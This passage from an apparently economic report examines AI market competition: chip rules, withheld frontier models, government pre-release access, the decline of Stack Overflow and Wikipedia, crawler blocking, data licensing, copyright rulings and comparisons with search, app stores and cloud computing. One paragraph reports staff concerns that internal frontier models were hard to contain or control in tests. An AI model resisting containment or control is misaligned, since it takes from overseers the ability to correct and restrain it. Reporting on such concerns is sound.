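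Chinese chips may replace some of what the developers lose. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that Huawei's chips already handle substantial traffic for one of its models. But it is easier to switch chips for running a finished model than for training a new one, and the chip rules threaten future models more than existing ones. American hosts can keep selling access to the Chinese models they have already downloaded.

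### Models that most customers cannot buy

Price data cover only what companies are willing to sell. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations to help them secure their software, citing a large improvement in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but a less certain practical gain in finding them.

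The case for restricting such a model is that defenders need time to repair their software before attackers get the same tool. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Moonshot took a similar precaution with K3.1 Pro, reducing its ability to write such attacks before publishing the parameters, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

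A restriction like this still leaves some companies worse off. A software firm outside Anthropic's programme could not buy Mythos Preview at any price, while a competitor inside it could use the model to find and fix flaws. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, but its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Most customers therefore waited about two months for a model of this class, and those whose requests triggered the safeguards still did not get the full model.

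Governments can also decide who gets access. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary arrangement giving the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Early access lets officials look for dangerous abilities before the public can use them. It also gives officials power over which companies may sell and when, and outsiders can do little to check how they use that power.

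Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that by November many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

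Withholding models can make the market look more competitive than it is. Raschka counts open-weight models' lag from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a lab keeps a much better model to itself for a year, the published lag won't grow, and may shrink as open-weight developers catch up with the released closed models. Customers would see low prices and a wide choice of models while the lab used the best one for its own research.

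If a lab kept its newest model private, it would do little harm to people who want explanations of existing knowledge, as long as the older models stayed on sale. It would matter more to the lab's competitors. The lab could use the model to develop software or medicines and sell those instead of access, and its rivals would have no equivalent model to buy. A lab could make this decision out of sincere safety concerns or to gain this advantage, so outsiders would need to see the test results to judge its reasons.

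## Checking whether public sources stay open and maintained

A customer who finds every model too expensive can go back to free public sources, as long as they are still open and up to date. But people who ask a model no longer visit those sources, which may weaken them. As the sources weaken, providers can charge more for access to their models.

### How a public source could decline

A public source such as Stack Overflow begins to decline when programmers ask a model about a new software library instead of asking there, so the answers stay in private chats. A source that loses visitors this way may also lose contributors, many of whom start as readers, and income from advertising or donations. Its pages then go out of date, and its owner may charge for access or block the companies that copy its pages to make up for the lost income. Either change gives people another reason to use a model.

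The evidence is much stronger for the start of this process than for the rest:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People ask a model instead of using the source | Causal, from comparisons with less exposed forums and languages |
| Fewer readers lead to fewer contributors | Causal in one case from before language models, otherwise correlation |
| Fewer readers lead to less income | Not visible at Wikipedia so far |
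| Fewer contributors make the content worse | Little direct evidence |
| Owners restrict access because of AI | Owners give this reason, and the timing fits |

### Which questions left Stack Overflow

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on four forums where ChatGPT was a poorer substitute. Two were Stack Overflow's Russian and Chinese counterparts, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two covered mathematics, which early versions of ChatGPT handled badly. After ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6 percent relative to the other forums. The 2024 journal version estimated this relative decline at 25 percent within six months of the release.

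This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that affected all five forums equally, such as a holiday, but not the effects of something that happened only to Stack Overflow in the same months. Still, the comparison is good evidence that ChatGPT caused much of the early decline.

The loss matters less if the missing questions already had answers. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to sort 54,600 questions from late 2020 to late 2025 by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33 percent before ChatGPT's release to 6.7 percent three years after it, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 53.8 percent. Many of the missing questions may therefore be like the one about Python's default lists, which the forum answered long ago.

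But the share of advanced questions can rise while their number falls. If the forum used to get 1,000 questions a week, 150 of them were advanced. Those 150 would make up 53.8 percent of a weekly total of 279. So if the total fell by more than 72 percent, the number of advanced questions fell too.

For the new library, we need to know what happened to subjects that already had few pages. Han and colleagues conclude that easy questions disappeared mainly from common subjects, which gave models plenty of text to learn from. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than that conclusion suggests. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions worsened by 0.13 percentage points for common subjects and by 0.11 for rare ones. Only the change for common subjects was statistically significant, but rare subjects accounted for about 0.2 percent of the labels users attached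 to questions, so a real decline in them would be hard to detect.

Some new subjects did get attention. Questions about OpenAI's API rose from 0.008 to 0.15 percent of the total. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* that the forum's regular answerers increasingly asked about new topics themselves.

Kim and colleagues tracked users from a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after. People who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more, while regular answerers wrote fewer answers. The first group's answers became more similar to GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions, and question posters accepted a smaller share of them. This is modest evidence against the hope that AI will turn many more people into useful contributors.

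Some of this shift would probably have happened without ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues sorted users by their activity in the first year, and people who ask unusually many questions in one year often ask fewer in the next.

### How many readers Wikipedia has lost to AI

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers above the usual search results, to all its American users. Most German and French readers did not get them by default until 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this delay to compare visits from search engines to the same half a million Wikipedia articles in English and German:

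| Average monthly search visits per article | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

If English visits had followed the German trend, they would have fallen by 10.8 percent. The extra loss is:

(1 − 0.157) / (1 − 0.108) − 1 ≈ −5.5 percent

A similar comparison with French gives a loss of 4.8 percent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that AI Overviews reduced search visits to English Wikipedia by about 100 million a month. But more than two thirds of the English decline also occurred on German Wikipedia, so that part must have another cause, such as people reading less in summer or using chatbots in both languages.

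The effect on people who saw AI Overviews was larger than 5 percent, because only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits fell by roughly 13 percent. The true figure may be lower, since Google introduced the feature in other countries later that year. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the referral measure used in the estimate.

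Wikipedia's total readership has fallen too. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* reports that people viewed 8 percent fewer pages from March to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The New York Times, in *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), reports the same percentage drop for the English edition in late 2025. These counts depend on distinguishing people from bots, which produced more than 88 billion views in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. Some crawlers imitate human visitors, so better bot detection can make readership appear to fall.

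Christophe Henner, a former chair of the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, doubts that AI is the main cause of the fall in page views. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026) argues that young people prefer short fragments in social media feeds to encyclopedia articles, and calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". Yearly page views across the foundation's projects fell from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, although the number of internet users grew by 83 percent.

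That is a 9 percent fall in nine years, hardly more than the 8 percent Wikipedia lost in one year. Although the two counts cover different projects and months, most of the net loss appears to be recent. AI may therefore have contributed more than Henner allows, although social media could also have taken more readers in the same period.

### Whether fewer readers mean fewer editors and less money

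The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27 that 1.5 billion people read Wikipedia each month, about 273,000 edit it and 7.7 million donate. Nearly 90 percent of visitors have historically come through Google, and the plan describes that traffic as in structural decline. If Wikipedia lost 5 percent of its readers, and they were as likely as everyone else to edit and donate, it would lose about 14,000 editors and 385,000 donors. The real loss would probably be smaller, because an AI summary can easily satisfy someone who only wants a fact such as the date of a battle, and that person was never very likely to become an editor.

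The best evidence that readers motivate contributors comes from a 2011 study by Zhang and Zhu, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, which used the Chinese government's blocking of Chinese Wikipedia as a natural experiment. Contributors outside mainland China could still edit, but they wrote less after losing much of their audience. A block removes readers far more suddenly than AI does, so we can't assume contributors will respond as strongly to AI. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite work by Lyu and colleagues on ChatGPT's effect on popular, recently created articles. Articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers lost more readers than the others, but the evidence that people edited them less was weaker.

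Wikipedia was losing editors long before language models. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) studied almost 25 years of the English edition in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*. Since edits peaked around 2007, monthly edits to articles have fallen by about 55 percent and the number of people making them by 69 percent. Henner finds that across all Wikimedia projects, new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while edits rose by 37 percent. He concludes that a shrinking group is doing more of the work, so each experienced editor who leaves is harder to replace.

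Reeves and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT changed these trends by comparing edits to discussion and policy pages with edits to articles. Edits to policy pages dropped by 22 percent relative to article edits when ChatGPT appeared, but the long-term trend did not change. Since 2022, newcomers have become more active on the pages where editors discuss articles.

This is only limited reassurance because article edits are the baseline, so the results would look the same if ChatGPT had reduced every kind of editing by 10 percent.

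There is also little sign yet that the encyclopedia has become worse. Henner, who warns of a crisis, says that it has more articles than ever and that their quality has risen. But a large stock of finished articles can hide a shortage of editors for years, because articles on subjects such as the Thirty Years' War need little upkeep. Articles on subjects such as new medicines may soon be wrong if nobody updates them.

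So far the Wikimedia Foundation is not short of money. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, reports that the foundation had "a very good financial year" in 2025–26. The foundation and its endowment together ended a financial year with more than half a billion dollars in assets for the first time. But the foundation fears that fewer visits will eventually lead to fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

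Wikipedia's donors may give out of loyalty even if they visit less, but a forum that sells advertising loses income when visits fall. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that losing 100 million visits a month would cost a site with advertising between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month.

AI can also send people to a public source. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that Reddit communities had more comments and more people commenting after exposure to AI Overviews. Google's summaries link to Reddit unusually often, and many people go there to talk as well as to look something up. A site will probably benefit less from being cited if a two-sentence answer can give readers everything it offers.

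### Blocking and charging AI crawlers

To keep AI companies out, website owners often start with robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may copy. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) measured how these instructions changed for the websites behind C4, a widely used collection of training text. Within a year, owners had fully restricted at least 5 percent of all the text in C4, but at least 28 percent of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources.

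A crawler can ignore robots.txt, so some site owners use stronger measures. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for many sites, can block crawlers on its own network and offers a way to charge them for each visit. The Wikimedia Foundation began limiting scrapers in spring 2026 but can stop only about 30 percent of abusive requests, according to the New York Times.

Website owners have reason to feel that AI companies give them little in return. Henner cites Cloudflare's figure that Anthropic's crawlers copied nearly 50,000 pages for every visitor Anthropic sent to a website. Search engines also copy pages, but they have traditionally sent readers in exchange.

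The programmer can still open a page in her browser after the site blocks crawlers, so the block doesn't affect her at first. It does affect people who need copies of many pages, including developers of new models. A leading company that copied a forum in 2022 keeps that text even if the forum blocks all crawlers in 2026, so the block raises the cost of competing with the companies that provoked it.

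### Whether paid licences favour the largest AI companies

Owners can also sell licences. OpenAI has signed deals with Reddit, the Guardian and News Corp, and Google, Anthropic and Amazon have made similar agreements. Peukert argues in an article for the website ProMarket that such private deals will concentrate both the AI and publishing industries. Negotiating and auditing a large contract takes lawyers and specialists whom a small developer can't afford. A contract may also be exclusive, or give one buyer a discount or earlier access. Independent journalists and small forums can't bargain with OpenAI the way a large publisher can.

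A newcomer also can't solve the problem by buying an archive once. In a large experiment by Peukert and his colleagues, personalised news recommendations lost their advantage in clicks after a day and a half without fresh data about what each reader had clicked. Knowledge about programming ages more slowly, but a model still needs text about next year's software.

Peukert proposes a statutory licence that would let any AI developer train on copyrighted web pages for a regulated fee. Collecting societies would distribute the money to both large and small rights holders. Peukert discloses that two such societies, VG WORT and GEMA, represent his interests as an author.

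How the fee is set could decide how many AI companies survive. Suppose five companies share $100 billion of revenue equally. Each has $4 billion left after paying for computing, and $3.5 billion of fixed costs. We can use the Cournot model from the discussion of economies of scale to compare a flat fee with a percentage of revenue:

| Charge | Companies that can stay | Price of an answer that costs 1 cent to compute |
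|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.25 cents |
| $1 billion from each company | 4 | 1.33 cents |
| 5 percent of revenue | 5 | 1.32 cents |

The flat fee leaves each company half a billion dollars short, so one has to leave the market. With five companies, the percentage fee also takes $1 billion from each, but they recover most of it by raising prices and spending less on computing. Users pay almost the same under either fee, but the percentage fee leaves them with five sellers instead of four.

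Licences for training data are probably a minor barrier for frontier developers today. Peukert describes multimillion-dollar deals, while Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research in half a year. Licences matter more for a small developer trying to build a cheap model. Peukert doesn't say how many deals are exclusive, and a newcomer can still train on everything that remains open.

### Payments that keep a source open

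The case for charging AI companies is that somebody has to pay to maintain public sources. Khattar and Kostakis give the example of OpenSSL, free software that protects much of the internet's traffic. It was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when a serious flaw called Heartbleed became public in 2014. The emergency funding that followed did not last.

The Wikimedia Foundation charges companies for high-volume access through its subsidiary, Wikimedia Enterprise, but its articles remain free under an open licence. A newcomer that can't afford the service may still copy them. Enterprise earned $8.3 million last year, more than twice as much as the year before, according to the New York Times.

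That is about 4 percent of the foundation's $208.6 million budget. No customer could do much damage by leaving, so Khattar and Kostakis's fear of corporate influence is about the future. To prevent such influence, they suggest a cap on the share of the budget that any one company or industry may supply. For them, payment becomes enclosure when a few companies agree the terms in secret, without community oversight.

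One proposed levy depends on how heavily a company uses public sources. In *Abundance vs. Scarcity*, Keller (2026) prefers a levy on sales of AI services, regardless of what text the company trained on. The proceeds would support publicly run AI models and the institutions that produce knowledge. Because this levy wouldn't require restricting access to individual pages, they could stay open to readers, researchers and new developers. A charge for each crawl works only if the owner can keep out everyone who hasn't paid.

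A levy needs a law and someone to decide who receives the money, and Keller admits that it looks like a distant possibility. Even organisations devoted to openness are starting to consider charges. Keller's own group, Open Future, has proposed that museums and libraries charge AI companies for bulk copies of public-domain works. Creative Commons, which writes the open licences that Wikipedia uses, has cautiously engaged with a standard for charging crawlers. Keller defends these steps as ways to cover costs, not to profit from scarcity. The distinction is reasonable, but a later manager who needs money could use the same barrier to charge as much as buyers will pay.

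### What courts have decided about training

Whether AI companies need licences at all depends on copyright law. American courts ask whether training is fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. The main rulings of 2025 pointed in different directions:

- In February, a federal judge in Delaware rejected the defence for Ross Intelligence, which had copied Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. Ross's product was not a generative model.
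- In June, a judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.
- Two days after that ruling, another California judge decided in favour of Meta, mainly because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books.

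European Union law lets companies mine text they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right in a machine-readable form, so a notice to crawlers can have legal force there. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. The same month, the High Court in Britain, which has its own rules, ruled that Stability AI's image model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, so the court did not decide whether training is lawful.

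Neither outcome is clearly better for the knowledge commons. If training needs no licence, a newcomer can use the same text as OpenAI, but contributors receive nothing through copyright. If training needs a licence, some owners get paid, but entering the market becomes more expensive. Anthropic's settlement equals about eight days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but a bill of that size would bankrupt most newcomers.

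Copyright protects only the wording of a page, not the facts in it, so even a strict ruling would not stop a company from explaining Python's default lists in new words.

### What AI adds to public knowledge

We have to weigh these losses against what AI contributes. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45 percent of the papers (roughly 325) came with proofs that a computer can check.

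Proofs that a computer can check partly address Williams's complaint that machine-written work exhausts volunteer reviewers. A mathematician can let the computer verify the argument, then focus on whether the theorem is the right one and why it matters. Anyone can build on these results, but OpenAI kept the model that produced them internal, so the public depends on the company to publish more.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has a tool that can explain a great deal of public knowledge. It doesn't replace a forum, because each answer goes only to the person who asked.

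Translation may be the largest opportunity. Henner notes that Hindi Wikipedia has about 160,000 articles for 600 million speakers, and Swahili Wikipedia about 80,000 for 100 million. Suppose an English article takes 2,000 tokens and its Hindi translation 3,000. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, translating it costs about a sixth of a cent, or $1,700 for a million articles. Checking the translations is the larger burden. If each takes a volunteer 15 minutes, a million would take 250,000 hours.

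Communities may also refuse help from language models. Reeves and colleagues report that English Wikipedia decided in March 2026, after long and sometimes heated discussions, to block text written by these models. Its editors worry about false claims and invented sources, which they have to find themselves.

A Hindi speaker can ask a model to translate or explain an English Wikipedia article that she couldn't otherwise read. But this doesn't create a Hindi page for the next reader. If she does this without opening Wikipedia, its editors also have no chance to recruit her.

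## What happened to prices in search, app stores and cloud computing

Courts and regulators have examined prices in search, app stores and cloud computing, where a few technology companies became the usual way to get something people needed. These markets can help us judge what AI companies might charge once people depend on them.

### How to use a comparison

A similarity between two markets matters only if it affects prices. Google and OpenAI both offer a text box to more than a billion people for free, but we can't infer from this what either company can charge. If Google could raise its prices because phones came with its search engine already installed, the comparison predicts high AI prices only if an AI company gets a similar position. So for each older market, we need to work out what kept prices up and then check whether AI companies have the same advantage.

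The most likely causes are economies of scale, network effects, switching costs, a lack of good alternatives, and control of defaults. A default is what people get if they don't choose, such as the search engine in a new phone's browser.

Authorities mostly investigate markets where customers complain, so these cases make concentration look more harmful than it usually is. To correct for this, we also need a case like hard disks, where three companies came to make nearly all of the world's supply and prices kept falling.

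### Search: free for users, expensive for advertisers

In August 2024, Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search and in the text ads shown with search results. Google handled about 90 percent of American searches. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to Apple, Samsung and other companies that made it the default search engine on their phones and browsers.

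The legal website JD Supra summarises the judge's account of how these advantages reinforce one another. Searches give Google data that improves its results, and better results attract more users. Advertisers follow the users, and Google uses the advertising revenue to pay for more default placements.

Google sells the advertisements by auction and writes the rules, so it can raise the price even though advertisers bid against each other. Suppose a florist bids $5 a click, a rival bids $3, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. The florist pays $3. If Google treats the rival's bid as 20 percent higher than it is, the florist still wins but pays $3.60. According to the ruling, Google achieved a similar effect by raising its rating of the runner-up's advertisement.

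A Google executive testified that the company had raised prices by about 5 percent for a typical advertiser and sometimes by 10 percent. Five percent is also the usual increase in the hypothetical-monopolist test. The government's courtroom slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quote the judge's findings that Google profitably raised prices "substantially above the competitive level" and that the product got worse. Google told advertisers less about the searches that triggered their ads and stopped letting them opt out of keyword matching, which shows an ad for searches other than the exact words the advertiser chose.

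People still paid nothing to search, but they may have paid more for what they bought. If one click in ten leads to a sale, the increase from $3 to $3.60 per click makes each bouquet $6 more expensive to sell, and the florist will probably pass part of that on to customers. Users could also get worse search results. The judge cited a 2020 internal study in which Google found that it could make its results significantly worse without losing search revenue.

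A free chatbot is therefore weak evidence that nobody is earning economic rent. We also have to check what advertisers pay and whether the answers are getting worse.

### What the courts did about Google

In September 2025, Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser or Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, and he let it keep paying to be the default as long as the deals were not exclusive. He was cautious partly because AI companies had begun to compete with Google.

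Both sides appealed. The states that sued alongside the federal government want a ban on payments for default status. They argue that without one, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole verdict overturned because, in its view, it won by competing on the merits (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

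In a separate case about the software that places advertisements on other companies' websites, Judge Leonie Brinkema also found that Google had broken the law, and in September 2026 she too declined to break it up. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) criticizes both judges for leaving Google with the tools it uses against competitors. Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs against Google in both cases, accepts that Google first captured the search market by making a better product.

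The government filed the search case in October 2020, and more than six years later it still has no final result. If an AI company gained the power to overcharge, its customers might pay the higher prices for just as long before a court could help them.

### Advertising and shopping fees in AI assistants

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* says the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. Some of those may have stopped advertising, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* counts every advertiser that has run a campaign since the launch.

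Advertising on ChatGPT is still a small business. In August, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users and earned advertising revenue at a rate of less than a dollar a year per user. Google earned about $198 billion from search advertising in 2024. Three months of advertising revenue at the August rate would have covered less than 3 percent of OpenAI's operating loss in the first quarter of 2026.

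*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that a language model works out what the user wants from several messages, and the system then runs an auction for the sponsored placement. OpenAI therefore controls the rules of its auctions, as Google does. It may also learn more about a customer than a search engine can. Someone who types "running shoes" into Google reveals less than someone who spends ten minutes telling ChatGPT about her sore knee, and advertisers may eventually pay a lot to reach the ChatGPT user.

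For now, OpenAI has little power over advertisers, who can spend their money with Google, Meta or Amazon instead. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports complaints from advertising agencies that they were not seeing results. In October, OpenAI added a visual ad format and better tools for measuring ad results (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). ChatGPT may push Google's ad prices down by giving advertisers another option.

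Users can also benefit, because an answer paid for by advertisers is free, even for the student whom a lone provider's $60 price shut out. However, advertisers may start to influence what the model tells her. OpenAI promises that they do not, but users can't easily check this because they never see the answer they would have got without the advertisement. Competition offers some protection, because users who dislike advertisements can switch to a provider without them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertisements.

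Shopping fees could work similarly. In September 2025, OpenAI let American users buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT and charged the sellers a fee on each completed purchase. Such a fee doesn't appear on the user's bill either, but sellers may raise their prices to cover it. Less public information is available about income from these fees than about advertising income.

At least one leading AI company has taken the same approach as Google, though the amounts are small so far. If rent appears later, it may not show up in the price of a ChatGPT subscription.

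### App stores: a commission that lasted more than a decade

Apple opened its App Store in 2008 and kept 30 percent of what customers paid for apps, roughly the share it already kept from song sales. Google chose the same rate for Android. Apple later extended the commission to digital goods bought inside apps, such as costumes for game characters.

The standard commission then hardly changed, although the app stores grew enormously. In 2016 Apple cut its commission to 15 percent for subscriptions after their first year, and in 2021 it did the same for developers earning up to $1 million a year. In a lawsuit by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers attributed the 2021 cut to investigations and lawsuits, not to competition. She also accepted an estimate, which Apple disputed, that the App Store's operating margin was above 75 percent.

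The 30 percent commission lasted because network effects and switching costs reinforced each other. Developers need to be where the customers are, and customers want the phone with the most apps. An iPhone owner who wanted to avoid Apple's store had to buy another phone and replace her apps, and a developer who found the commission too high had no other way to reach her.

Epic challenged this in August 2020 by offering Fortnite players a 20 percent discount if they paid Epic directly. Apple and Google removed the game from their stores, and Epic sued both. In 2021 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Epic had not proved Apple to be a monopolist under federal law, but she ordered Apple to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. Apple allowed links to outside websites but charged a 27 percent commission on purchases made through them. Developers also had to pay about 3 percent for card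 processing, so using the links saved them almost nothing. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and banned any commission on those purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but said Apple could seek some fee.

Epic did better against Google. A jury found in 2023 that Google had an illegal monopoly, and the two companies later proposed a settlement that would cut most of Google's fees to 20 percent or less.

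### Why lower commissions did not mean cheaper apps

When the European Union's Digital Markets Act took effect for Apple in 2024, Apple offered developers new terms with lower commissions. A study by the consultancy Analysis Group found that developers on those terms paid about 10 percentage points less in commission on average, but left prices unchanged or raised them for roughly nine products out of ten. Apple paid for the study and has an interest in the result, though the finding is close to what economic theory predicts.

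Suppose that at a price of p dollars, a developer sells 10 − p thousand copies of an app. The store takes a share t of the price, and each customer costs the developer c dollars to serve. The developer's profit, in thousands of dollars, is:

profit = (10 − p) × ((1 − t) × p − c)

The price that makes this as large as possible is:

best price = (10 + c / (1 − t)) / 2

| Cost of serving each customer | Best price at 30% commission | Best price at 15% commission |
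|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $2 | $6.43 | $6.18 |

If an extra customer costs nothing to serve, the commission takes the same share of the developer's profit at every price, so lowering the commission doesn't change the most profitable price. This is roughly the situation for a game costume. The developer gets an extra $3,750 from the lower commission, while the customer pays the same price, at least at first. The customer may gain later if the money leads to more or better games.

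The developer of an app built on a language model pays for tokens, so each customer adds a cost. Halving the commission would lower the app's price, but by only 25 cents in the example.

Spotify once charged $12.99 a month in its iPhone app and $9.99 on its website, so an app store's commission can raise what people pay. But a seller that can avoid the commission on its own website also has a reason to raise its app price, to steer customers to the website. We therefore can't infer from the gap how far prices would fall if the commission were removed everywhere.

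AI companies usually pay app store commissions rather than collect them. At the standard rate, Apple takes $6 a month in the first year from a $20 chatbot subscription bought in an iPhone app. There would be more reason to worry about AI if people began to reach other businesses mainly through assistants, because the assistants' owners could then charge those businesses a commission.

### Cloud computing: high returns and few departures

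For companies that buy model access, cloud computing is the closest comparison. Businesses build software on both, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell both. The *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) by the CMA, Britain's competition authority, found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic computing and storage in 2024, while Google had 5 to 10 percent.

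The price evidence is less clear for cloud computing than for search, because some cloud services became more expensive and others cheaper. But Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years, a sign of lasting market power that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown. The CMA noted that UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, so if prices were 5 percent too high, they overpaid by about £500 million.

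Fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider each year. Many customers told the authority that the cost of leaving outweighed the benefit. One obstacle was the egress fee, which a cloud company charges for moving data out of its systems. Providers also offer different features and interfaces, so a customer may have to rebuild its software and retrain its staff.

*Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) argues that egress fees matter little. It cites a report for the European Commission that puts the one-off cost of transferring data below 1 percent of a customer's yearly cloud spending. The British authority considered the fees a key barrier, especially for smaller customers and those that store a lot of data.

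Both views can be right. Suppose two companies each move 200,000 gigabytes at five cents per gigabyte, which costs $10,000. One does heavy computing and spends $2 million a year, so the fee is 0.5 percent of its annual bill. The other only stores the data, at two cents per gigabyte a month, and the same fee is 21 percent of its $48,000 annual bill.

Cloud providers widely offer discounts for committed spending, which influence where customers run their software, but the CMA found that rivals can compete profitably against these discounts. This makes Anthropic's discounts for customers that commit to a minimum spend look less worrying, as long as a rival has enough chips to serve those customers.

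Microsoft's licensing caused more concern, because it sometimes charged Amazon and Google more for its software than it charged its own cloud customers. Suppose a database costs $100 on Microsoft's cloud and Microsoft charges Amazon $120 for it. Amazon then has to charge $20 less for computing to match Microsoft's total price, even if its computing is just as good. Hogg and Bulla warn that cloud companies could use AI models in the same way, through bundled discounts or early access. They welcome OpenAI's decision to sell on clouds other than Microsoft's.

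### New rules on leaving a cloud provider

Under the European Union's Data Act, cloud companies may currently charge only the costs directly linked to a switch, and from January 12, 2027 they may not charge for switching at all (Bundesnetzagentur's *switching charge*). *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists what customers may still have to pay. Providers can pass on the actual cost of moving data for a customer that uses two clouds in parallel, and they can enforce penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. Customers may also need engineers to reconnect their applications and may have to pay both providers during the move.

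Britain has relied on voluntary changes so far. The 2025 investigation recommended considering Amazon and Microsoft for strategic market status, a designation that lets the authority impose rules on a particular company. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) reports that the two companies agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days for British customers that switch, even if they move only one service. That improves on the waivers companies introduced in 2024, which Hogg and Bulla criticise for requiring a full exit within a short time.

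In October 2026, the authority found that AWS and Microsoft had dropped the fees and connected their data centres to rivals', but that customers still faced barriers (Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). It has not ruled out a formal cloud investigation. It also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft in business software and plans to check whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot.

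A ban on switching fees would do less for a company that wants to change models. In Marshall's survey, most companies that replaced a model needed weeks of engineering, which regulators can't eliminate. Rules could help more with an agent's stored memory or a company's searchable documents, because a provider can make these easy or hard to move elsewhere.

### Hard disks: three makers and falling prices

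The hard disks in these data centres come from an even more concentrated market. About a dozen companies made them in the mid-1990s, but mergers and departures had left only three by 2016: Western Digital, Seagate and Toshiba. Their market shares were roughly 40, 40 and 20 percent, which gives a concentration index of about 3,600, compared with just over 4,000 for business spending on AI models.

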